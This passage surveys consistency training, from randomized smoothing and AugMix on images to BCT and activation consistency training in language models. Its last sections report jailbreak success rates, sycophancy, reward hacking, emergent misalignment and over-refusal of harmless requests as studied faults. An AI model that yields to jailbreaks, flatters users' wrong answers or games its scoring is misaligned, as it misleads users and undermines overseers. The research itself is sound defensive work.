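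Jeong and Shin object that votes and confidences can differ greatly. With σ = 0.5, if a network gives "cat" a confidence of 0.55 on every noisy copy, "cat" wins every vote and the radius is the largest the sampling allows, about 1.9. If a network instead gives "cat" 0.99 on nine copies out of ten and predicts "dog" on the tenth, its average confidence in "cat" is much higher, but the radius is only 0.64. On a test digit from MNIST, their network gave lower and more consistent confidences than networks trained with SmoothAdv or MACER.

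### What the entropy term does

Two predictions of (0.5, 0.5) agree perfectly, but the slightest fluctuation then decides each vote. Entropy is 0.69 for (0.5, 0.5) and 0.33 for (0.9, 0.1), so the entropy term pushes the average prediction away from uniform. Without this term, a large λ often made the predictions nearly uniform.

The choice of penalty matters less when λ is well chosen. Jeong and Shin tested several penalties on MNIST with σ = 1. The average certified radius was 1.620 without a penalty, 1.729 with the KL part alone, 1.732 with the squared distance between the two confidence vectors, and 1.740 with the full loss. The squared distance, the simplest Siamese penalty, produced more than nine-tenths of the full loss's gain. At λ = 20, the radius fell to 1.677 with the squared distance but was 1.720 with the full loss, so the main benefit of the more complicated loss is that λ needs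 less careful tuning.

Like Sajjadi and colleagues' second penalty, the entropy term cannot prevent the network from collapsing to a confident constant answer. On MNIST with σ = 1, accuracy without an attack was 93.0% at λ = 20, 73.2% at λ = 25 and 15.2% at λ = 50. The collapsed network still has very large certified radii. At λ = 50, certified accuracy at a radius of 3.5 was 9.3%, compared with 0.6% for the well-tuned network.

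Stability training collapsed much sooner. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1 and a penalty weight of 5 or more, its certified accuracy was 10.0% at every reported radius. Its average certified radius was 0.381, a tenth of the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify. A network that gave every image the same class would have the same average.

### Certified accuracy by radius

The table compares the methods at σ = 0.5. "Noise training" means training with the ordinary label loss on noisy images. Accuracy at radius 0 is the accuracy of the vote without an attack. For CIFAR-10, the table shows SmoothAdv results for both the default settings and the best settings from a search over hundreds of models.

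| Dataset | Training method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Noise training | 99.2% | 96.8% | 89.7% | 67.3% | 1.553 |
| MNIST | Noise training with consistency | 99.2% | 97.6% | 93.0% | 78.5% | 1.657 |
| MNIST | SmoothAdv | 99.0% | 97.3% | 93.2% | 81.1% | 1.687 |
| MNIST | MACER | 98.5% | 96.2% | 90.0% | 72.2% | 1.594 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise training | 65.7% | 42.8% | 22.0% | 8.3% | 0.525 |
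| CIFAR-10 | Noise training with consistency | 64.3% | 50.6% | 36.2% | 22.8% | 0.720 |
| CIFAR-10 | SmoothAdv, default | 64.4% | 49.0% | 33.6% | 21.8% | 0.689 |
| CIFAR-10 | SmoothAdv, tuned | 53.1% | 44.9% | 37.2% | 29.1% | 0.717 |
| CIFAR-10 | MACER | 64.2% | 49.9% | 34.8% | 20.2% | 0.691 |
| ImageNet | Noise training | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0.733 |
| ImageNet | Noise training with consistency | 55% | 50% | 44% | 34% | 0.822 |
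| ImageNet | SmoothAdv | 54% | 49% | 43% | 37% | 0.825 |

On CIFAR-10, adding the consistency loss to plain noise training lowers accuracy without an attack by 1.4 points, but raises certified accuracy by 14 points at radius 1 and nearly triples it at radius 1.5. Both rows use the same network, noise and voting procedure. Training on pairs in which both copies were made with random noise provably improves robustness here, which none of the earlier methods based on random pairs could show for a bare network.

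The results against SmoothAdv are closer. Jeong and Shin emphasise that their average certified radius on CIFAR-10 is higher than the tuned SmoothAdv model's (0.720 against 0.717), but each figure comes from a single training run. The tuned model certifies more images at radius 1.5 and fewer at small radii. On MNIST, SmoothAdv is ahead. The ImageNet figures rest on 500 test images, so differences of one or two points between methods mean little.

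With σ = 1 on CIFAR-10, adding the consistency loss to the tuned SmoothAdv model raised the average certified radius from 0.785 to 0.816, the highest in the comparison. Accuracy without an attack fell from 45.6% to 41.7%, so the combination traded away further accuracy for robustness.

### Training cost

The stronger argument for the consistency loss is that it takes little compute. Jeong and Shin trained each method on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, using one graphics card.

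| Training method | Training time | Memory | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | 4.6 hours | 2.9 GB | 0.525 |
| Noise training with consistency | 8.7 hours | 2.9 GB | 0.720 |
| SmoothAdv, tuned | 23.1 hours | 3.0 GB | 0.717 |
| MACER | 14.1 hours | 9.4 GB | 0.691 |

The second noisy copy roughly doubles the time for noise training. Using four or eight copies instead of two added only about 1% to the average radius on MNIST. SmoothAdv takes longer because it runs PGD during training. These times also depend on the number of epochs. The MACER paper, for example, reports 61.6 hours for 440 epochs on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25.

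The table does not show how much tuning each method needs. SmoothAdv has four settings, and the best ones for the main network did slightly worse than the defaults on two smaller networks. The consistency loss used λ = 10 on all three networks and improved on noise training each time, although SmoothAdv with default settings did slightly better on the two smaller ones.

Jeong and Shin also found that a small test sample had inflated MACER's result. *MACER* reports an average radius of 0.556 on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, based on 500 consecutive test images. On all 10,000 images, the method's average was 0.531, below 0.544 for SmoothAdv and 0.552 for the consistency loss.

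### What the certificate does not cover

The guarantee applies to the vote, so it no longer holds if someone deploys the trained network without noise to save time. Certifying one image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Prediction without a certificate is faster, at 0.15 seconds for 100 noisy copies of an ImageNet image, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, compared with 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also exploit abstention, because a perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius may bring the vote so close to a tie that the classifier declines to answer, even though the winning class has not changed.

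Heavy noise also destroys information that the classifier needs. Without an attack, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers were 67% accurate with σ = 0.25, 57% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1. The consistency loss does not restore this accuracy, and in most of the comparisons above it reduces it slightly further.

The certificate limits the Euclidean length of the attack, while most of the tests in earlier sections limited the change to each pixel. On CIFAR-10, changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.74, so a radius of 1.75 covers every attack within that budget. The best model in Jeong and Shin's comparison certifies 25.2% of test images at this radius and classifies 52.3% correctly without an attack. TRADES had an accuracy of 53.1% under AutoAttack at almost the same budget and 84.9% on clean images. The smoothed classifier's 25.2% is a proven minimum and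 its true robust accuracy may be much higher, but even its clean accuracy is lower than the accuracy of TRADES under attack.

The conversion is worse on larger images. Changing each of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet picture by one brightness level moves the picture by 1.52, just outside a certified radius of 1.5. However, higher-resolution images tolerate more noise, which allows a larger σ and partly offsets the problem.

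*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) has the same mismatch when it compares attacks that limit the change to each feature with Euclidean certificates of the same numerical size. It presents the comparison as a consistency check and states that this does not prove protection against all the attacks. Other noise distributions suit other norms. For example, Li, Wang and colleagues derive an ℓ₁ guarantee from Laplace noise.

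A certificate also guarantees only that an answer is stable. If a new, unlabelled image has a certified radius of 1, no perturbation shorter than that changes the answer, but the answer may still be wrong. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) states the wider objection in its title. Jeong and Shin themselves warn that people could easily misuse smoothing in practical systems and gain a false sense of security.

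### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent research mostly changes other parts of the procedure. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) still describes Jeong and Shin's loss as one way to train a base classifier, but focuses on an alternative in which a diffusion model removes the noise from each copy before classification. This also aims to make the votes steadier, but by cleaning the input instead of training the classifier to tolerate noise. The denoised images differ somewhat from real photographs, and this difference is the covariate shift in the paper's title.

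*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) varies the noise level by input instead of using one level for all. With a fixed σ, low noise limits the certified radius on easy images and high noise makes hard images unrecognisable. The consistency loss can reduce this trade-off but not remove it.

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) keeps the vote but improves the calculation of the radius by using local Lipschitz continuity (a limit on how fast the output can change near an input) and better confidence intervals. Cohen and colleagues' bound is tight only when we know nothing about the network except its vote shares, so knowing this limit as well can justify a larger radius. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) extends smoothing to models that predict a number, replacing the vote with the average of the noisy predictions.

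## Agreement across everyday image corruptions

Fog, sensor noise and file compression also change an image, but nobody chooses them to make a classifier fail. The error rate over typical changes matters more here than the worst-case error rate, so training on randomly altered copies is more likely to work than it is against an attacker.

Researchers measure corruption robustness on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, which alter standard test images with at least 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion, each at five strengths. A fair test keeps these corruptions out of training, because networks tend to memorise the particular distortions they train on.

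### How AugMix makes its copies

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, train on three versions of each image: the original and two random mixtures. The program makes a mixture as follows:

1. Pick one to three operations at random, such as rotating, shifting or reducing the number of colour levels, and apply them to the image one after another.
2. Repeat this from the original image until there are three altered images.
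3. Average the three with random weights that sum to one.
4. Average the result with the original image, again with a random weight.

A long chain of operations soon makes a picture unrecognisable. Mixing several short chains varies the picture but keeps it closer to the original. Hendrycks and colleagues left out brightness, contrast and other operations that overlap with the test corruptions, and added no noise or blur.

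The training loss is

ℓ(p₀, y) + λ · ⅓ [KL(p₀, m) + KL(p₁, m) + KL(p₂, m)]

where p₀ is the prediction for the original, p₁ and p₂ are the predictions for the mixtures, and m is the average of all three. The second term is the Jensen-Shannon divergence extended to three vectors. For (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.3) it is 0.022. With λ = 12, the value in the original implementation, this adds 0.26 to the loss, compared with a label loss of 0.105 if the first class is correct. A version with only one mixture did less well, and a third mixture added little.

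The table gives error rates averaged over four network designs. Mixup, one of the comparison methods, blends pairs of training images.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.4% | 29.0% | 55.6% |
| Mixup | 5.2% | 23.5% | 52.6% |
| Adversarial training | 17.3% | 27.2% | 55.2% |
| AugMix | 5.1% | 12.5% | 38.3% |

AugMix more than halves the error on CIFAR-10-C without raising the clean error. Adversarial training triples the clean error and barely helps with corruptions, probably because fog or blur changes pixel values by much more than the attack budget allows.

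Researchers usually report a model's error on ImageNet-C as a percentage of the error of AlexNet, an older network. AugMix lowered the average of this relative error from 80.6% to 68.4%, and also lowered the plain error rate on clean images from 23.9% to 22.4%.

### What the agreement term adds

AugMix combines new training images with a consistency loss. Hendrycks and colleagues separated the effects of the two on a wide ResNet, which had error rates of 26.9% on CIFAR-10-C and 53.3% on CIFAR-100-C after ordinary training.

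| Training images | Agreement term | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single random chains | No | 17.0% | 43.6% |
| Single random chains | Yes | 14.7% | 40.8% |
| Mixtures | No | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| Mixtures | Yes | 11.2% | 35.9% |

The mixtures account for 13.8 of the 15.7 points gained on CIFAR-10-C, and the agreement term for 1.9. The gains split similarly in Tack and colleagues' experiments with two attacked copies. The agreement term still removes about one in seven of the errors that remain after mixing on CIFAR-10-C, and one in ten on CIFAR-100-C.

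### Gaussian noise at several strengths

AugMix remained weak against noise. *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis, 2021) addresses this with nearly the same loss as stability training, with a KL divergence penalty weighted by λ. Each noisy copy gets its own noise level σ, drawn uniformly between 0 and σ_max, so that the network cannot adapt to a single strength. For small noise, the average divergence is about σ_max²/6 times the sum of the eigenvalues of H, the curvature matrix whose largest eigenvalue virtual adversarial training penalises. With the CIFAR-10 settings, σ_max = 0.2 and λ = 0.2, the loss multiplies that sum by only 0.0013.

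The next table shows the accuracy of an 18-layer ResNet on clean images and under impulse, shot and speckle noise, none of which appeared in training.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, noisy | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.3% | 60.3% | 75.8% | 30.6% |
| Adversarial training | 85.8% | 79.3% | 59.5% | 50.0% |
| TRADES | 83.8% | 77.8% | 61.4% | 50.8% |
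| AugMix | 94.9% | 85.0% | 76.4% | 57.0% |
| Varied Gaussian noise, label loss only | 91.6% | 89.9% | 67.8% | 65.5% |
| Varied Gaussian noise, with agreement | 93.6% | 90.9% | 72.8% | 68.4% |

The agreement loss helps more on clean images (2 and 5 points) than on noisy ones (1 and 3 points). This fits the underfitting that Zheng and colleagues saw when they trained on noisy images directly. But the last two rows differ in more than the agreement loss, because the version without it applies its label loss only to noisy images.

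The "unseen" noise is also a fairly mild test, since all three types resemble Gaussian noise. Across every kind of corruption in CIFAR-10-C except Gaussian noise, a wider network trained with AugMix scored 90.0%, compared with 87.7% for noise training. Adding both penalties to the loss gave 92.1%. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis suggest that AugMix deals mostly with broad, smooth changes and noise training with fine-grained ones.

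### Confidence that matches accuracy

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 70% of the images it classifies with 0.7 confidence. To measure this, researchers group predictions by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. If a group has an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 80%, the gap is 10 percentage points. The expected calibration error averages these gaps, weighted by group size. The root-mean-square version squares the gaps before averaging, so large gaps count for more.

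Ordinary networks become badly overconfident on corrupted images. On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix reduced the root-mean-square error from 23.0% to 8.5%. On the three types of noise above, training with varied Gaussian noise and the agreement term reduced it from 30.4% to 5.6% for CIFAR-10 and from 34.1% to 9.0% for CIFAR-100. Without the agreement term, the error was 7.1% for CIFAR-10 and 12.3% for CIFAR-100.

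Adversarially trained networks were sometimes even better calibrated, despite their lower accuracy. Standard adversarial training had a calibration error of 2.2% on noisy CIFAR-10 images. TRADES had 2.6% on noisy CIFAR-100 images but 16.7% on noisy CIFAR-10 images, where it was underconfident. A consistency loss does not require calibration, because the penalty is zero if a network gives the same wrong class a probability of 0.99 on both copies.

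### Margin divided by sensitivity

*Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (Khazem, 2026) adds two penalties to the label loss. The first is (1 − γ)² whenever the margin γ, the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, is below 1. The second is the KL divergence between the predictions for the clean image and for a copy with mild noise and blur.

A theorem motivates the combination. Let L be the local Lipschitz constant, meaning that within some ball around the image, no difference between the correct logit and another logit changes by more than L per unit of distance. Then no perturbation inside the ball that is shorter than

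γ / L

can change the predicted class. The proof is short. The correct logit starts at least γ ahead of every other, and a perturbation of length r can reduce that lead by at most Lr. With γ = 3 and L = 2, the image is safe up to a distance of 1.5, provided the ball is that large.

Training with the consistency loss does not give a value for L, because L has to hold at every point in the ball, including those an attacker would choose, while the loss averages over random copies. In the earlier linear classifier with 3,072 pixels, the score changes by 1 per unit of distance in the worst direction, so L is 1, but the change averages only about 0.014 along random directions. Using that average as L in the theorem would give a safe radius of about 70 for an image with a score of 1, when the true distance to the boundary is 1. The KL divergence also compares confidences, whereas L concerns logits.

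Khazem acknowledges this gap and treats the loss only as an "empirical proxy" for sensitivity. Sensitivity, measured as the logit change per unit of distance and averaged over ten noise draws per CIFAR-100 test image, fell from 4.87 to 3.52, while the margin rose from 2.31 to 3.64. The ratio of margin to sensitivity rose from 0.47 to 1.03, but this is a ratio of averages and not a certified radius. The paper gives the same two margins for two different network designs, so one of the labels may be wrong.

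With a 50-layer ResNet, Khazem's method raised accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 39.9% to 43.5%, and on clean ones from 87.6% to 91.1%. AugMix did better on all four families of corruption, including noise and blur, which Khazem's method had used in training. All these figures are low. AugMix scored 44% in Khazem's tests but almost 89% on CIFAR-10-C in its own paper, which used a different network, so the comparison may not reflect what either method can do.

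The calibration results look stronger, but most of the improvement is available without a consistency loss. On CIFAR-100, the expected calibration error fell from 24.6% to 3.1%. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant after training, reduced the ordinary network's error to 3.4% and that of Khazem's network to 2.7%.

### Corruption-trained networks under attack

Neither Hendrycks and colleagues nor Khazem ran adversarial attacks on their networks, and Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis ran none in their main experiments. Hendrycks and colleagues did add fixed wave patterns to CIFAR-10 images. The ordinary network's error rate exceeded 80% for fine patterns, and the AugMix network was far more robust to them. But these patterns don't depend on the network or the image, so an attacker could design much more damaging ones.

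In the closest published test, a comparison in the TRADES paper, a network trained with stability training had almost no accuracy under PGD. The method with varied Gaussian noise uses nearly the same loss. Its noise may be stronger than in that test, which could help a little, but there is no reason to expect it to be nearly as robust as TRADES.

*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar pattern without a consistency loss. They fine-tuned an ImageNet network on batches in which half the images had random noise. It became much more accurate than an ordinary network on ImageNet-C, but only slightly more accurate under adversarial attack. Robustness did not carry over in the other direction either, as an adversarially trained ImageNet network had severe drops in accuracy on some corruptions.

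They also tried noise that is partly random and partly optimised. They trained a small generator network to find the noise distribution that raises the classifier's loss most, then drew each pixel's noise independently from that distribution. Training the classifier on this noise further improved its accuracy on ImageNet-C. It should help much less against adversarial attacks, because the generator does not take the image as input and so cannot match the sign of each pixel's change to the gradient.

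### When agreement is more informative than confidence

Agreement can also be used at test time to identify predictions that people should not trust. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, applied six mild changes to each test image, including a two-degree rotation, slight noise and JPEG compression. Their consistency score combines how often the predicted class stays the same with how little the confidence changes. They compared this score with the confidence in the predicted class, which needs no extra passes through the network.

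The table gives the probability that each score ranks a correct prediction above a wrong one or, in the last two rows, a clean image above an attacked one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Task | Consistency score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on clean images, convolutional networks with a retrained last layer | 0.819 | 0.876 |
| Errors on clean images, transformers with a retrained last layer | 0.855 | 0.891 |
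| Errors on clean images, networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 0.904 | 0.920 |
| Errors on CIFAR-10-C, all corruptions | 0.828 | 0.835 |
| Images attacked with PGD, budget 2/255 | 0.829 | 0.370 |
| Images attacked with PGD, budget 8/255 | 0.726 | 0.023 |

On clean images the consistency score was worse than confidence and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Kalita and Singh explain this with an inequality. A change to the image can alter the predicted class only if

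γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

where γ is now the lead of the predicted class over the runner-up and Δ is the resulting change in the logits. The network's clean output already contains γ. Agreement can therefore add information only if, among images with equal margins, the logits move further for wrong predictions than for right ones. On clean images they hardly did, and ranking predictions by this movement gave 0.515, almost the same as guessing.

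Agreement becomes useful when confidence is inflated. On the noise corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.38. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. Agreement under blur alone scored 0.878 on these images, compared with 0.753 for the margin. But combining agreement with confidence gave Kalita and Singh a clear gain only when they had labelled examples of similar noise. When they fitted the combination on other families of corruption, the gain under noise was 0.002.

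Ordinary PGD also inflates confidence, because it keeps raising the loss after the image has crossed the decision boundary. A value of 0.023 means attacked images nearly always had higher confidence than clean ones. Unusually high confidence would therefore reveal this attack, although an attacker could avoid that by stopping earlier.

Kalita and Singh then ran an adaptive attack designed to also keep the wrong prediction steady under the six image changes. With a strong emphasis on steadiness and a budget of 8/255, the consistency score fell to 0.05, but only 9% of the attacks changed the prediction. They conclude that an attacker can rarely achieve both aims. But with a weaker emphasis, the attack succeeded on 86% of images, and the score separated these from clean images with a probability of only 0.67. Kalita and Singh tested only one attack objective, with 20 steps, and do not claim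 adversarial robustness.

The inequality also provides a limited guarantee that needs no Lipschitz constant. For each image in an unlabelled set, the method computes the largest value of √2 · ‖Δ‖ across the six changes, where Δ is the shift in the logits. It sets a threshold that this value exceeds on at most about 5% of the images, then certifies any new image whose margin is above the threshold. The chance that an image is certified and one of the changes still alters its class is at most 5%, and this bound held in all 84 runs. The guarantee covers only these six mild changes, on images like those used to set the threshold. For the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, it certified just 1.2% of images.

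Predictions can stay the same when an image is changed and still be wrong. Kalita and Singh removed 98% of the bird and cat pictures from the CIFAR-10 training images. The network then recognised only 9% of test images from those classes, but its predictions for them stayed the same under 82% of the changes.

### When the right answer changes

Every method above assumes that the perturbation does not change the correct answer. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that swapping colours can turn a picture of one bird species into a picture of another. Similarly, a handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9, so a network that gives the same answer to both must be wrong about one of them.

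Huang, Halbe and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency*, propose a penalty for these cases, called DAIR. It compares the two label losses instead of the two outputs:

λ · (√ℓ(p(x), y) − √ℓ(p(x̃), ỹ))²

Here x̃ is the altered input and ỹ is its own correct label. Suppose the network gives (0.9, 0.1) for the 6 and (0.1, 0.9) for the 9. Both predictions are right, and both label losses are 0.105, so the DAIR penalty is zero. The KL divergence between the two outputs is 1.76, and training could reduce it only by making the network wrong or less certain.

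Huang and colleagues tested this on two practical tasks. In the first, a dialogue system tracks what a user has asked for, such as a train to a named city. They scrambled the letters of place names in the training data and changed the correct answers to match. In the second, a model answers questions about pictures, such as how many zebras there are after an editing program has removed one. In the table, "still right" is the share of questions answered correctly for the original picture that the model also answered correctly for the edited one.

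| Training | Dialogue, familiar names | Dialogue, new names | Pictures, accuracy | Pictures, still right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 54.83% | 48.44% | 45.89% | 57.92% |
| With altered copies | 59.15% | 53.11% | 48.32% | 56.31% |
| With altered copies and KL agreement | 51.24% | 40.53% | 48.20% | 34.79% |
| With altered copies and DAIR | 59.98% | 56.09% | 49.75% | 71.61% |

Forcing the outputs to agree made the dialogue system perform worse than it did with no altered data. It hardly affected overall accuracy on the picture questions, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown the damage.

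The same KL penalty helped slightly when the edit removed an object irrelevant to the question. It lowered the share of answers that changed from 7.47% to 7.07%, and DAIR lowered it to 6.33%. But when λ, the weight on agreement, was large, DAIR raised consistency to as much as 98% and lowered accuracy by six or seven points.

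## Agreement across rewritten prompts in language models

A language model may answer a question correctly but change its answer when the user adds "I think it's B". Consistency training treats a plain prompt and the same prompt with misleading or manipulative text added as two versions of one input, and teaches the model to behave alike on both.

Researchers have mainly used consistency training in language models to counter sycophancy and jailbreaks. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated view even when that view is wrong. A jailbreak is text added to a harmful request that gets a model to comply when it would otherwise refuse.

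A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and returns a confidence vector over the possible next tokens. It builds an answer by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. Words have no brightness levels, so text has no natural equivalent of a budget of 8/255. Whoever builds the training pairs has to decide which additions to a prompt should not change the answer.

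### Matching the answer

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) comes from Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. It works in three steps:

1. Give the model the plain prompt and record its answer y, including any step-by-step reasoning.
2. Add misleading text to the prompt, such as a suggestion that one of the options is correct.
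3. Train the model to produce y from the altered prompt.

The loss is the ordinary cross-entropy on the recorded tokens:

−Σₜ ln p(yₜ | altered prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

When y is sampled from the model's output on the plain prompt, the average loss over many samples is the cross-entropy between the plain and altered outputs, as in stability training. Unlike stability training, BCT fixes the answers before training starts, so the loss is lowest when the altered prompt produces the same probabilities as the plain prompt did before training.

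Chua and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo on 10,000 such pairs, mixed with an equal number of ordinary instructions. They picked the suggested option at random so that the model would learn to ignore the suggestion instead of always rejecting it. They measured how much more often the model gave a particular wrong answer when the prompt was biased towards it. For comparison, they trained a control model on the same kind of answers, but with plain prompts only.

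| Misleading feature | Before | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (used in training) | 23 points | 16 points | 3 points |
| Average of eight others | 43 points | 38 points | 27 points |

These are reductions of 86% and 37%. The transfer to features absent from training is encouraging but varied widely. After training, the model was still almost as likely to change its judgment when the two texts it was comparing swapped places, perhaps because that prompt contains no added text to ignore. Varied wording in training also mattered, since the average reduction on the other features was 20% when the suggestion was phrased in only one way.

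### Matching the internal state

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) introduces activation consistency training (ACT) and compares it with BCT. ACT compares the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer, and does not use its answer.

They first tested the idea without any training. While Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, processed an altered prompt, they overwrote its activations with those from the plain prompt. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. When they overwrote only a single middle layer, it avoided the suggestion 65% of the time.

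ACT trains the model to produce those activations itself. The loss is

average over t and l of ‖hₜ,ₗ(altered prompt) − h⁰ₜ,ₗ(plain prompt)‖²

where hₜ,ₗ is the activation for token t after layer l, and h⁰ is the value computed with the weights the model had before training. A stop-gradient holds h⁰ fixed.

The two prompts have different lengths, so the loss needs matching tokens to compare. Irpan and colleagues use the longest ending the prompts share. This covers the whole question if the user's opinion comes before it, but leaves very little to compare if the added text comes last. They had tried matching at all positions, but training became unstable.

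### Why the plain copy stays fixed

In both BCT and ACT, gradients flow only through the pass on the altered prompt. A symmetric two-branch loss would update the model through both passes, and without labels, training could settle on either answer. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.95 when the request is plain and 0.20 when it comes with a jailbreak. A symmetric penalty falls to zero whether both probabilities become 0.95 or both become 0.20. BCT and ACT can only pull the 0.20 towards the 0.95.

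SimSiam also stops the gradient on one side, but its target comes from the current weights and shifts as they change. Here the targets are answers recorded from the model with its initial weights, so they stay fixed. A model that gave every prompt the same answer would still have a high loss, because the recorded answers differ from prompt to prompt. These answers serve as labels, and their quality is limited by the model that produced them.

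### Results on sycophancy

Irpan and colleagues trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the question sets that Chua and colleagues had used. They tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, with and without a wrong suggestion from the user.

They also ran two baselines. One, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the plain-prompt answer relative to the answer the model gives to the altered prompt. The other trains the model on answers GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote for the earlier study. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of questions on which the model avoided the wrong suggestion, and the second is its accuracy on unaltered questions.

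| Model | Before | Older answers | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.8 / 52.8 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.7 / 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 70.3 / 77.3 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 80.0 / 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 64.0 / 65.3 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 74.0 / 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 79.5 / 82.3 |
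| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 81.4 / 66.4 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 89.2 / 89.1 |

On the Gemma models, ACT and BCT perform about equally well. In most cases they gain 9 to 15 points over the untrained model, with little or no loss of accuracy. Irpan and colleagues conclude that the two reduce sycophancy equally well. This is less clear for Gemini, where ACT's gain of 0.7 points is within the statistical error and its accuracy fell by 2.5 points.

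The older answers lowered Gemini's accuracy by 24 points. This supports one of the main practical arguments for consistency training, that a model trained on its own fresh answers does not inherit an older model's weaknesses.

### Results on jailbreaks

For the second experiment, Irpan and colleagues applied several kinds of jailbreak to a public collection of harmful requests. They kept only the cases in which the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbroken version, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model.

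The table shows the two largest recent models. The ClearHarm and WildguardTest columns give the share of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better. The XSTest and WildJailbreak columns give the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered. Here the older answers came from the previous generation of Google models.

| Model | Training | ClearHarm | WildguardTest | XSTest | WildJailbreak |
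|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 76.4% | 55.5% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Older answers | 6.1% | 17.4% | 83.3% | 69.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | DPO | 5.6% | 14.1% | 86.0% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ACT | 56.3% | 38.7% | 94.2% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | BCT | 11.0% | 18.4% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Older answers | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
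| Gemini 2.5 Flash | DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

BCT blocked far more attacks than ACT on both models, but it also made Gemini refuse about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, up from one in fifty. Irpan and colleagues attribute part of this increase to how they chose the training settings, and expect that adding examples of harmless requests would help. The two harmless sets contain only 86 and 105 requests, so these refusal rates could be off by about nine percentage points either way.

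The case for training on fresh answers is also weaker here. The Gemini model trained on older answers let through somewhat more attacks than the one trained with BCT, but it answered more harmless requests.

Using both losses gave about the same result as BCT alone, though the two methods seem to change the model differently. In the sycophancy runs on Gemma 3 4B, BCT moved the activations for the two prompts further apart, and ACT hardly reduced the BCT loss.

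### When the plain answer is already bad

Irpan and colleagues filtered their jailbreak data because training towards a bad answer to the plain prompt could make a model consistently unsafe. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested models that were faulty from the start by fine-tuning open models to show one of four faults, then applying consistency training. The table gives the average change in how often the fault appeared, in percentage points, and the number of runs out of 20 in which it became rarer.

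| Fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | −55.2 (20 runs) | −48.5 (19 runs) |
| Emergent misalignment (broad bad behaviour after narrow bad training) | −17.2 (19 runs) | −17.5 (19 runs) |
| Reliance on spurious correlations | +9.5 (6 runs) | −13.2 (14 runs) |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 (2 runs) | +10.0 (7 runs) |

Sycophancy rose under both methods, although the increase under BCT was not statistically significant. Africa and Mani explain that these models were often sycophantic even on the plain prompts, so the targets contained the sycophancy that the training was meant to remove.

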